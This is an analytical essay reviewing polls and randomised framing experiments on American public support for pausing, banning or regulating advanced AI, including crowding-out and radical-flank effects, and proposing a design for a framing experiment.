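Several of these sponsors had a stake in the results. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the prohibition it asked about, and Bryson Gillette sells advice to companies on their public image. The AI industry made Alex Bores a leading target when he ran for Congress, and his new organisation commissioned the poll that Gold reported. Polls from such sponsors don't always find more worry than those from news organisations, even though the sponsors can choose questions that favour their position. Half of the voters in Bores's poll said that AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's.

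The samples and interview methods differ too. Some firms interviewed adults, others registered voters or likely voters. AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling and interviews some people by telephone. Public First polled entirely online. Fox News drew its 1,001 voters from a national voter file; 746 answered by telephone and 255 online after receiving a text message. People may answer a live interviewer differently from an online survey, and perhaps they are less willing to tell an interviewer that they don't know.

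The news also changed between polls. Data for Progress published its results on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay calling on the industry to pace frontier AI development. Public First began interviewing the day after the essay. By the time AP-NORC began its poll, Trump had called the warnings a hoax.

The partisan gap seems to have widened over this period. Democrats were 9 points more favourable than Republicans to the Sanders and Casar bill. Harris voters were 14 points more favourable than Trump voters to Politico's pause, and by the end of the month Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. Republicans may have learned their side's position from Trump's remark. But the polls also asked different questions, and Politico grouped people by past vote instead of party, so the same pattern might have appeared without the remark.

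Even the effect of age reverses between polls. In the Axios Harris poll of May 2025, 91% of baby boomers wanted businesses to take AI slowly, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. In the Fox News poll that December, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a careful approach, and AP-NORC also found more concern among the young. Young people may have changed their minds as entry-level jobs began to look less secure. Or older voters may care more about China, which the Fox News question mentioned and the Axios Harris question, by the available account, did not. An advocate who uses only one of these polls to choose an audience could easily choose the wrong generation.

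### Asking the same people about slowing and banning

Some of these problems disappear when a pollster asks the same people about both policies. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, did this in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* draws on the 2023 edition, in which the same respondents gave their views on both slowing AI down and banning AI smarter than humans. Any difference in support between the two policies can't be due to the sample, the month or the sponsor.

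Showing every respondent every proposal is a better way to compare policies, but it is not a way to compare frames. Respondents who have just agreed to slow AI down may agree to a ban to sound consistent, or may refuse it because the slowdown now looks like the moderate choice. They can also agree to every proposal, because they give up nothing by agreeing.

The polls of 2025 and 2026 are even weaker evidence on this point. Data for Progress and Public First got answers 20 points apart, but their polls differed in the policy, the options, the arguments, the sample and the week. With so many differences between only two results, the gap is consistent with a "whether" frame raising support for restrictions by ten points or lowering it by ten.

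More people chose caution than the alternative, whether pollsters offered "continue" with its benefits, "rapid" with a mention of China, or "about right" on its own. The closest result was among Trump voters, who preferred Politico's pause to continued development by 44% to 40%. Because caution led under all three wordings, no single wording can explain the lead. The size of the lead, and whether it is for a slowdown, a pause or a ban, still depends heavily on the options offered.

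## What happens when wording or message is randomly assigned

An open letter dated 22 March 2023 called for a six-month pause. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about the idea, after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and cited fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of those surveyed, 69% supported a pause on some kinds of AI development. *New survey*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warned that mentioning the signatories may have influenced the answers.

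The firm checked this later in the month with a split sample, which is still the closest test of how wording affects support for a pause. It randomly gave respondents one of three versions:

- the bare question, with no mention of a letter (58% supported the pause)
- the question with the supporters' case (61%)
- the question with the cases for and against (60%)

*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) found that opposition ranged from 19% to 23% across the versions tested. They concluded that the differences in wording among these versions had little effect. Chance could easily have produced a gap of three points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap would be about 4.3 points, so the true effect of the supporters' case could be anywhere from slightly negative to seven points.

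Support among respondents shown the supporters' case was eight points lower in the split sample than on 3 April, although the case was the same. If the firm had asked only the bare question the second time, someone comparing the two polls would have concluded that the supporters' case raised support by 11 points, whereas the estimate from random assignment is about three.

All three groups judged the same policy, and none was asked how to build AI safely. The split sample therefore measures the effect of adding arguments to a question about a pause, and that effect was small.

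### A more neutral question and a lower number

The early poll in which 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed one and 70% wanted regulation was a separate survey that month. Elsey and Moss ran it for Rethink Priorities, a think tank, with 2,444 American adults. They worried that respondents would say what they thought the pollster wanted to hear, so their question mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000 and said that others disagreed.

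This 51% is nine points below the 60% for the two-sided version in the split sample, partly because more people took no side in Elsey and Moss's survey (24%) than in the split sample (19%). Among people who did take a side, support for the pause was 67% in Elsey and Moss's survey and 74% in the split sample, a gap of seven points. Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral wording explains the difference. That may be right, but they also used a different online panel and a statistical model to make the answers representative of the country.

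Elsey and Moss found that 70% of respondents thought a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. When Monmouth University asked nearly the same question in January, only 55% were in favour. This 15-point gap between similarly worded questions is considerably larger than the gap Elsey and Moss attribute to neutral wording.

Some changes in wording seem to matter more. When a YouGov poll asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a date, 44% said very or somewhat likely. When Elsey and Moss gave deadlines, 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. The answer options also differed, but someone thinking of the year 3000 can sensibly give a different answer from someone thinking of 2033.

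Support for a pause did not vary with party in this survey, though Democrats were more supportive of an FDA-style regulator than other respondents were. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may have imagined companies pausing by themselves, without government involvement. If so, a question about pausing could be *less* partisan than a question about guardrails, as long as the question leaves out who would enforce the pause. The partisan gaps of September 2026 suggest that this may no longer be true.

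Elsey and Moss called their results preliminary, partly because the topic was new to most people, who might have been giving "pseudo-opinions", answers they made up on the spot. A sentence or two should easily change such answers, but the split sample suggests that opinions about a pause, at least, were not that easy to change.

### One sentence about progress or danger

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, included a ban among their outcomes. They surveyed 1,936 American adults from 17 to 27 March 2020, long before ChatGPT, and randomly assigned them to four texts:

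- a "social progress" sentence, that some people say AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems
- a "Pandora's box" sentence, that some people say AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity"
- both sentences, in random order
- neither sentence

Respondents then rated their support for developing AI, for public funding of AI research and for "banning artificial intelligence altogether". Bingaman and colleagues reversed the scores for the ban and averaged the three answers into a 0-to-4 index of support for AI.

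The averages were 2.59 for people who read about progress, 2.41 for people who read about danger, 2.55 for people who read both sentences and 2.50 for people who read neither. Only the gap between progress and danger was statistically significant, at 0.17 standard deviations ($d = 0.17$). With a random person from each of these two groups, the one who read about progress would be more supportive of AI about 55% of the time.

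That is a small effect for a sentence that mentions the end of humanity. The index combines three answers, so it doesn't show how the sentence affected support for a ban. Reading about danger might have reduced support for public funding without increasing support for a ban.

Respondents also saw either no pictures or one of three sets: the Amazon Echo and the logo of Apple's Siri, two friendly robots, or menacing machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures made no clear difference alone, but they did when combined with the text. Support for AI was highest (2.70) among people who read about progress and saw the Echo and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read about danger and saw the film machines. This might reassure advocates who worry that films make AI risk look silly, although lower support for AI in general doesn't show that people would take a policy seriously.

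### Four hundred words

Another research team thought one sentence was too little to change many minds, so in May 2024 it tested longer texts. About 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of just over 400 words about AI's benefits, such as better diagnoses and personalised teaching. Others read an article of similar length about risks on the same topics, such as students no longer learning to write. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

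Compared with the definition alone, the article on benefits raised support for further AI development by 0.24 points, and the article on risks lowered it by 0.67. The article on risks also made people consider federal regulation more important, but only by 0.21 points. The article on benefits had no significant effect on how important people considered regulation.

Reading about risks changed support for development about three times as much as it changed support for regulation. This may be because most people already wanted regulation, which left less room for an increase. If so, any message about danger should raise support for a pause more than support for regulation, but the experiment didn't measure support for a pause.

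It did ask respondents to rate a statement with the same structure as a conditional prohibition, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise "before releasing more AI applications". Agreement rose by 0.31 points among people who had read about risks. The condition would be very demanding, since nobody ever understands all such problems. But it concerns releasing products, so a company could agree to it and keep training more capable models.

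Two details make these numbers less reliable. The researchers report the same pair of effects, 0.24 and −0.67, for support for development and for whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, so one of the pairs may be a copying error. They also excluded everyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so its hasty respondents were not excluded, and random assignment no longer guarantees that it resembles the other two groups. Comparing the two article groups with each other mostly avoids this problem, and their support for development differed by 0.91 points.

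### Fear, hope and a six-month pause

For a dissertation at Oxford, a master's student wrote three articles about AI risk and randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of them or none. All three articles explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe if people misuse it or lose control of it. The fear version covered only these risks. The hope version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. Participants then answered Rethink Priorities' questions about a six-month pause and an FDA-style regulator.

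The fear article raised support for a pause the most. Support for a pause was more likely among participants who said they felt afraid and less likely among those who said they felt hopeful. All three articles raised support for regulation above the control group's level. The hope article raised it the most, but the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. The student attributes the hope article's effect partly to readers finding it more credible and being more confident that regulation would work.

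The hope article is fairly close to a "how" message, since it describes a danger that people are learning to manage. The fear article is only partly a "whether" message, because it describes the danger but doesn't discuss whether anybody should build the technology. Still, the pattern is consistent with talk of solutions raising support for guardrails and talk of danger alone raising support for a pause. It also suggests that an advocate who reassures people enough to make regulation seem workable may make a pause seem less necessary.

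Three articles are weak support for this conclusion, and they probably differed in more than emotion, as the student acknowledges. Participants' feelings were not randomly assigned, so people already inclined to support a pause may be more easily frightened. The student also admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes it more likely that some results are flukes.

The dissertation offers a little evidence on whether talk of extinction makes people give up. Participants who read either the fear article or the hope article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information about AI risk and start conversations about it. The effects were fairly small, and people don't always do what they say they will in a survey, but fatalism should have made participants less likely to say these things.

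### Beliefs change more than policies

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, to read about its energy use and emissions, or to read nothing. Half of the texts quoted a scientist and half quoted a journalist. Respondents then reported both their beliefs and their policy preferences on scales from −100 to 100.

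The negative texts lowered people's belief that AI would help the environment by 29 points but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points. The positive texts lowered that support by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Brodeur and colleagues had registered in advance that they expected the negative texts to increase support, so they used a one-sided test, which gave $p = 0.027$ for the 5.4-point increase. A two-sided test, which also allows for a decrease, would double that to 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

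The positive texts had a much larger effect on support for another policy, government subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI. Support rose by 15 points. The texts had described how AI could save energy in buildings, so the subsidy followed directly from what people had just read. This suggests that a message raises support most for the policy it obviously leads to, so a general warning about AI may raise support for a pause less than a warning that explains why time would help.

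Scientists and journalists were about equally persuasive, but Engagious thought its conservative participants distrusted warnings from AI executives. Both findings could be true, because a scientist differs much less from a journalist reporting on scientists than an AI executive does from a news story about a real attack.

To make these experiments comparable, the table divides each change by the difference between the highest and lowest possible answers. It omits the Oxford dissertation, whose ranking of the articles is more useful than its effect sizes.

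| What people read | Compared with | Outcome | Change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence on danger (Bingaman and colleagues) | A sentence on progress | Support for AI, 0 to 4 | −0.18 | 4.5% |
| A 405-word article on risks (May 2024) | A definition only | Support for development, 1 to 7 | −0.67 | 11% |
| The same article | A definition only | Importance of federal regulation, 1 to 7 | +0.21 | 3.5% |
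| Texts on environmental costs (Brodeur and colleagues) | Nothing | Belief that AI helps the environment, −100 to 100 | −29.4 | 15% |
| The same texts | Nothing | Support for regulating AI companies, −100 to 100 | +5.4 | 2.7% |
| Texts on environmental benefits (Brodeur and colleagues) | Nothing | Support for subsidies, −100 to 100 | +15.4 | 7.7% |

Support for regulation rose by about 3% of the scale in two experiments with different subjects, lengths and samples. This is a change in the average rating, not in the percentage of people who support regulation. A rise of 0.21 on a seven-point scale is equivalent to about one person in five moving up one step while everyone else stays the same, and many of those who moved would have supported regulation already.

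### New words or new information

Advocates sometimes argue over single words, such as whether to say that an AI "thinks". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of rewording. Four groups read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. A fifth group read a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks from AI, which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons.

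Among the 718 participants in the final sample who read either the human or the mechanical language, the choice between the two made little or no difference to their opinions. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and found some positive evidence that any immediate effect is small. The Doomsday packet changed people's views substantially, even though only 97 people in the final sample had read it. Information about danger therefore seems to matter far more than whether the language is human or mechanical. But Hou and colleagues measured beliefs about matters such as losing control of AI and whether safety testing works, and did not ask about a pause or a law.

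Experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly gave each one of four readings. Three were warnings, including an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 experts continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

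He also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The possible answers included "never" and "eventually, but not soon", and most of the safety researchers preferred the second. The question therefore also covers whether to build it, and the answer options are good. Researchers could easily ask the public the same question after randomly assigning them a message.

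Other studies have used real campaign material. In April 2023, *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* surveyed 300 people, 50 for each survey, before and after they saw media items such as a CNN interview with Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must pause. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes surveys before and after a 13-minute talk by Soares at Harvard and the conversation that followed. These designs are more realistic than those using a mock article, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the message from people's wish to please the surveyor. The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend.

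### Told that there are no safeguards

The experiment that comes closest to comparing "how should it be built" with "whether it should be built" is a short one in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Some learned that the project had safeguards, some learned that it had none, and a control group heard nothing about safeguards. All three groups then rated their support for the project.

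In the control group, 54% of AI researchers supported the project and 20% opposed it. Among those who knew it had no safeguards, 22% supported it and 56% opposed it. Each group had about 180 researchers, so the 32-point gap in support has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. It is by far the largest effect in any of these studies.

The groups were judging different projects, and a project without safeguards really is worse, so the difference isn't a framing effect. But the result suggests that many researchers in the control group had assumed some unmentioned safeguards. If the public does the same, a message that asks how to build AI safely could strengthen the assumption that somebody will build it safely, and make people more willing to let the work continue. A message that asks whether to build AI and stresses the missing safeguards could have the opposite effect. Both predictions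 are guesses, since the scenario was about a model with experiences rather than a dangerous one, and it had nothing to do with law.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a much larger experiment, which 14,239 people in seven countries completed in December 2025. It used a conjoint design, in which respondents chose between two invented regulations whose features the researchers varied at random. Each regulation would strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Every respondent compared nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

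People chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation, or about 56% of the time against 44%. The true preference is stronger than this, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, and respondents couldn't express a preference between safety and innovation. If the gap in the other 57% of pairs was $g$, then

$$0.57 \times g \approx 12, \quad \text{so} \quad g \approx 21$$

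When one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, roughly 61% chose safety. The preference was weakest in China, where it was not statistically significant, and among the strongest in the United States. Overall, respondents also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, which matters for a pause that depends on a treaty.

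The researchers gave each feature neutral wording of similar length and began each set of choices with both the benefits and the risks of AI. This is one of the more careful experiments on AI policy, but every proposal was a regulation that left development legal. A respondent who wanted a ban could only choose the proposal that mentioned safety, which is the same choice that someone who wanted better testing would make.

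### When the other side replies

Most of these experiments gave people one side of the argument and asked for their opinion straight away, but real campaigns have opponents. According to Bingaman and colleagues, 2007 research by the political scientists Chong and Druckman suggests that a frame seen alone can shift opinions in its direction, while two competing frames can cancel out. Someone who reads both that AI could end humanity and that it could cure diseases may keep roughly the opinion she started with, or end up somewhere between the two sides.

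The group that read both sentences in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment provides a small test of this idea. Compared with no sentence, the progress sentence raised support for AI by 0.09 points and the danger sentence lowered it by 0.09. If the two effects simply cancelled, people who read both would have averaged 2.50. They averaged 2.55, and with about 470 people in each group, a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Bingaman and colleagues report no evidence of cancelling, but the separate effects were so small that the experiment could hardly have detected it.

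In the split sample on a pause, adding the opponents' case to the supporters' case reduced support from 61% to 60%. This is weak evidence that support would withstand real political opposition, because a sentence in a poll is very mild compared with an advertising campaign or a president who says that a pause would hand victory to China.

Competition could also change which question works better. Suppose that a "whether" message raises support for a pause by 8 points when people hear it alone, and a "how" message raises it by 4. If opponents spend most of their money attacking the idea of a pause, the 8 points might shrink to 2 while the 4 points survive. A one-sided experiment would then recommend the wrong message. (The numbers are invented, but the assumption about money is fairly realistic, since a pause would cost AI companies much more than a testing rule.)

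It is even less clear how long the effects last. Bingaman and colleagues measured only immediate opinions and recommended studying how long changes last and what repeated exposure does. Field also didn't assess whether changes in opinion lasted, and Hou and colleagues think that language with no immediate effect might still matter after months of exposure. The lasting effects could therefore be smaller than those in the table, because people forget what they read, or larger, because in real life they would read it again.

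If a message raised support by 6 points and the effect halved every two weeks, less than half a point would remain after eight weeks. An advocate might still use that message in the week before a vote, but it would be a poor way to build lasting support.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a test that directly compares the "how" and "whether" framings. Such a test would not be especially difficult to run, and the existing studies suggest what it should include.

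Everyone should first read the same facts, perhaps 150 words on what frontier AI can do, what companies are trying to build, an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, and the benefits that developers expect. Without this, a "whether" message could win only because it contained more alarming news. The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of four groups:

1. **How.** They read that the question is how companies can build more powerful AI safely, with reasons for thinking that testing, security and outside inspection could make it safe.
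2. **Whether.** They read that the question is whether anybody should build more powerful AI, with reasons for thinking that the public should decide this before companies go ahead.
3. **Both.** They read both messages, in random order.
4. **Neither.** They read a neutral passage about AI.

All the passages should be the same length, come from the same source and be about equally frightening. The "both" group would therefore need shorter versions of the two messages. No passage should name a policy that people will later rate, because respondents might just repeat it. A riskier design would change only one word, "how" or "whether", but the results on human and mechanical language suggest that such a small change would do very little, and campaigners don't use messages that differ by one word.

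Everyone would then rate the same policies in random order: guardrails, a slowdown, a six-month pause, a prohibition on superintelligence until stated conditions are met, and a permanent ban. The researchers should register one main comparison before they begin, such as support for the pause in the "how" and "whether" groups. Four groups make six pairs, so five policies give 30 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of those would probably look significant even if no message had any effect.

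Half of each group should also read the same opposing message before they answer. The message could be that restrictions would let China take the lead and delay new medicines. A month later, the researchers should ask the same people the same questions again without showing any message.

The number of people depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For two groups with support $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number needed in each group is

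$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, which means that an experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For support of 50% in one group and 55% in the other,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25 + 0.2475)}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}560$$

or about 1,600 per group after allowing for a few unusable answers. Four groups would need about 6,400 people. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take nearly three times as many.

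By the same formula, an experiment with 300 people in each group could reliably detect only differences of at least about 11 points when support is near 50%. The Oxford dissertation had groups of this size if they were equal. With 50 people in each group, the difference would have to be about 28 points. A framing effect of 5 points would be large enough to matter in politics, but most of these studies were too small to detect it reliably.

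The opposing message and the follow-up make the experiment more expensive. To detect a 5-point difference among only the people who read the opposing message, the researchers would need 1,600 of them in each group, or 12,800 people altogether. If 30% of participants didn't return after a month, they would have to start with about 18,000. That is expensive but not unreasonable, since the seven-country experiment had more than 14,000 participants.

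Asking about the policies before the messages as well as afterwards would allow a smaller sample. If people's earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers would roughly halve the number of participants needed. But people may stick to what they have just said. Hou and colleagues partly avoided this by using different questions on the same topic before and after the reading, but that is harder with a specific policy such as a six-month pause. Asking the earlier questions a week in advance would probably work better.

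The researchers could also measure the effect of leaving out a ban by giving some respondents a list without the two prohibitions and asking everyone to choose one policy from their list.

Suppose the experiment found that asking whether AI should be built raised support for a pause by 5 points and left support for guardrails unchanged. Advocates of guardrails would then lose little, at least with the public, if others asked that question. If it raised support for a pause but lowered support for guardrails, they would have to decide how much they valued a pause. If the groups hardly differed, as in the 2023 split sample, both sides could stop claiming that public opinion favours their question and argue instead about which question is more honest and which policy is better.

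## Whether one question crowds out other concerns and options

People on every side of this debate accuse others of using up the public's attention. Campaigners for a ban think that talk of testing makes a ban harder to imagine, because asking how to build AI safely assumes that it will be built. Critics of biased or unreliable AI often say that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI already harms.

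Both complaints are about crowding out, which happens when raising one concern or policy reduces attention to, or support for, another. It could affect people's worries, their support for policies or the agendas of institutions. Someone who reads about extinction might stop worrying about deepfakes. Someone who hears about a testing rule might decide that a pause is unnecessary. A parliamentary committee might spend a year on superintelligence and never discuss who pays when an AI agent breaks into a company. Evidence about one of these effects doesn't settle the others, because voters could, for example, keep all their worries while the committee still ran out of time.

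### Does fear of extinction displace other worries?

The claim that extinction risk is a distraction became common in 2023, after the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. An editorial in *Nature* that year said that "narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York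 Times* to keep the writing similar across topics.

Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. The P-values are adjusted for the number of tests, and the threshold is again 0.05.

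| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| The same | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| The same | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
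| The same | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they didn't reliably change what people thought about present harms. Five of the six estimates for the latter are increases, though only the February one is clearly more than chance.

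The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have less impact. Critics had predicted this effect, but it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The June experiment asked about impact again with more people and found a small increase. The increase's unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May looks unlikely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

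That headline is less careful. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential risks, and AI as more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, points out that people can think extinction is less likely without being less concerned about it. But the post overstates the evidence in the other direction when it concludes that the headlines about extinction clearly increased concern about immediate harms, because the increase found in February was weaker in June.

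A bigger limitation is that participants could give everything a high rating on the ten-point scale. Newspapers have limited front-page space and campaigners have limited time with politicians, so they have to choose which concerns to raise. Forcing participants to choose would be a harder test. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the earlier experiments to rank risks and to say how important other social problems were, but their article reports only the separate ratings.

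The experiments also measured concern, not which policies people consider. A participant who read about extinction could stay just as worried about biased hiring software but stop considering audits of it, because a ban on AI now seemed like the only serious option for a government. Hoes and Gilardi would have recorded no distraction. The May experiment included questions about AI governance and policies, but the article doesn't report the answers. No group read about whether to build AI as opposed to how, so the study can't show which question narrows people's thinking more.

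One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that concern about present harms might still reduce concern about extinction, even if the reverse doesn't happen. FrameWorks Institute's focus groups suggest that this is possible, since examples of injustice turned the conversation away from existential threats. The commenter argued that halting development would also delay many present harms, but that someone who thinks the real problem is a racist chatbot may be satisfied with a less racist one. This is plausible, but it is a guess about support for policies, and testing it would require a different kind of experiment.

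### Green defaults and the carbon tax

No published experiment seems to have tested whether hearing about guardrails reduces support for banning or pausing AI. Many people in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted both regulation and a conditional prohibition, but the poll can't show how many more would have wanted the prohibition if nobody had mentioned regulation.

The closest experiments are about climate change. In 2019, a team of behavioural scientists published six studies on whether support for a carbon tax of $40 per ton changes when people can also choose a milder policy. The milder policy was a nudge, which steers people without forbidding anything. It would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

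The first study asked 201 people to imagine that they were policymakers. Half could introduce the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them introduced it. The other half could introduce the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% of them introduced the tax, alone or with the nudge.

The researchers then tried describing the tax as more painful and replacing the green nudge with one that enrols workers in a pension. In later studies, they let people decide about one policy before telling them about the other. They also repeated the experiment with 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy.

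| Comparison | Tax alone, or first | Nudge also on offer, or first |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first study | 72% | 63% |
| Tax described as more painful | 46% | 38% |
| Painful tax, new participants | 45% | 26% |
| Painful tax, with a pension nudge instead | 44% | 44% |
| Tax decision first or nudge decision first | 61% | 43% |
| The same, policy school graduates | 76% | 59% |
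| The same, final study | 70% | 60% |

Support for the tax fell by 8 to 19 points in all seven comparisons that used the green nudge. Chance could explain three of the smaller falls individually, but probably not the whole pattern. The pension nudge made no difference, so people weren't simply reluctant to introduce two policies at once.

The effect ran in only one direction, as about 86% supported the green nudge whether or not they had considered the tax first. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope that they could solve the problem at little cost, and participants did tend to rate it as at least as effective as the tax. In the final study, the researchers told some people how little the nudge would achieve before asking about the tax. Among these people, support for the tax was 72% rather than 60%, while support for the nudge hardly changed.

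If AI policies work the same way, hearing about audits and incident reporting first will lower support for a pause, but hearing about a pause first won't lower support for audits. Advocates of guardrails could avoid lowering support for a pause by acknowledging that audits won't stop anybody from building superintelligence. Soares already makes that point about laws against deepfakes, and the climate studies suggest that making it wouldn't reduce support for those laws much.

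The pension result suggests that a minimum age for AI companions might not reduce support for a ban on superintelligence, as long as people see chatbots for teenagers and superintelligence as separate problems. But campaigners who lead with present harms usually want people to see these as one problem. If they succeed, voters may feel that the age limit has dealt with AI, just as the green default seemed to deal with the climate.

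There are good reasons not to carry the numbers over to AI. A carbon tax raises people's heating bills, which gives them a motive to believe that something cheaper will do. A ban on superintelligence takes away a product that nobody owns yet, so the motive should be weaker. (The evidence for this reason is mixed. Making the tax sound more painful reduced support for it but didn't increase crowding out, whereas telling people that the revenue could lower other taxes did help.)

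The other reason is that researchers could fairly call the nudge a weak policy. Economists widely agree that a carbon tax would do much more, so anyone who dropped the tax for the nudge was probably making a mistake. With AI, people disagree about whether strict guardrails would be enough. Someone who decides she doesn't need a ban after hearing about a law that lets the government block dangerous training runs may have a sensible reason. Her decision is sound if Amodei is right about how quickly safety research can progress, but it is the same mistake as dropping the carbon tax if Lifland is right.

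Pollsters could test this cheaply by asking half of their respondents about guardrails first and then about a pause, and asking the other half in the opposite order. If the guardrails question crowds out a pause, support for a pause should be lower when that question comes second.

### Radical groups and moderate ones

Advocates of guardrails have the opposite worry, that people who demand a ban will make everyone concerned about AI look extreme. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radical groups on its moderate ones the radical flank effect. It could hurt the moderates if the public doesn't distinguish between the groups, or help them if they look reasonable by comparison.

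Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two experiments with a total of 2,772 people. In the first, on animal rights, participants read about two groups. They all read the same description of the second group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty on factory farms. The researchers varied the first group's goal and tactics. It wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals, and its activists either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence.

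When the first group used radical tactics, people supported the peaceful second group more. The second experiment, on the climate movement, had the same result. The gain was about 0.14 standard deviations both times, so it is real but small, comparable to the effect of one sentence about progress or danger on support for AI. But radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them.

A radical goal did not have this effect. Support for the moderate group showed no clear difference whether the first group wanted better farms or an end to all meat-eating. This matters for AI because groups like ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have a radical goal but use ordinary tactics, such as books, petitions and meetings with legislators. Their closest match in the experiment is the group that marched peacefully to end all meat-eating. Average support for the moderate group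 was 5.12 among people who had read about these marches and 4.90 among those who had read about peaceful marches for better farms. With roughly 280 people in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap that small. People did identify more with the moderate group after reading about the radical goal, which is not the effect that advocates of guardrails fear.

A proposal to ban superintelligence may not make guardrails look moderate, because the ban itself already looks moderate to many people. Participants gave the group with the radical goal far less support than the group that wanted kinder farms (2.53 against 4.46), whereas polls in September 2026 found majorities against building superintelligence. A proposal to end all AI research permanently would probably contrast more with guardrails.

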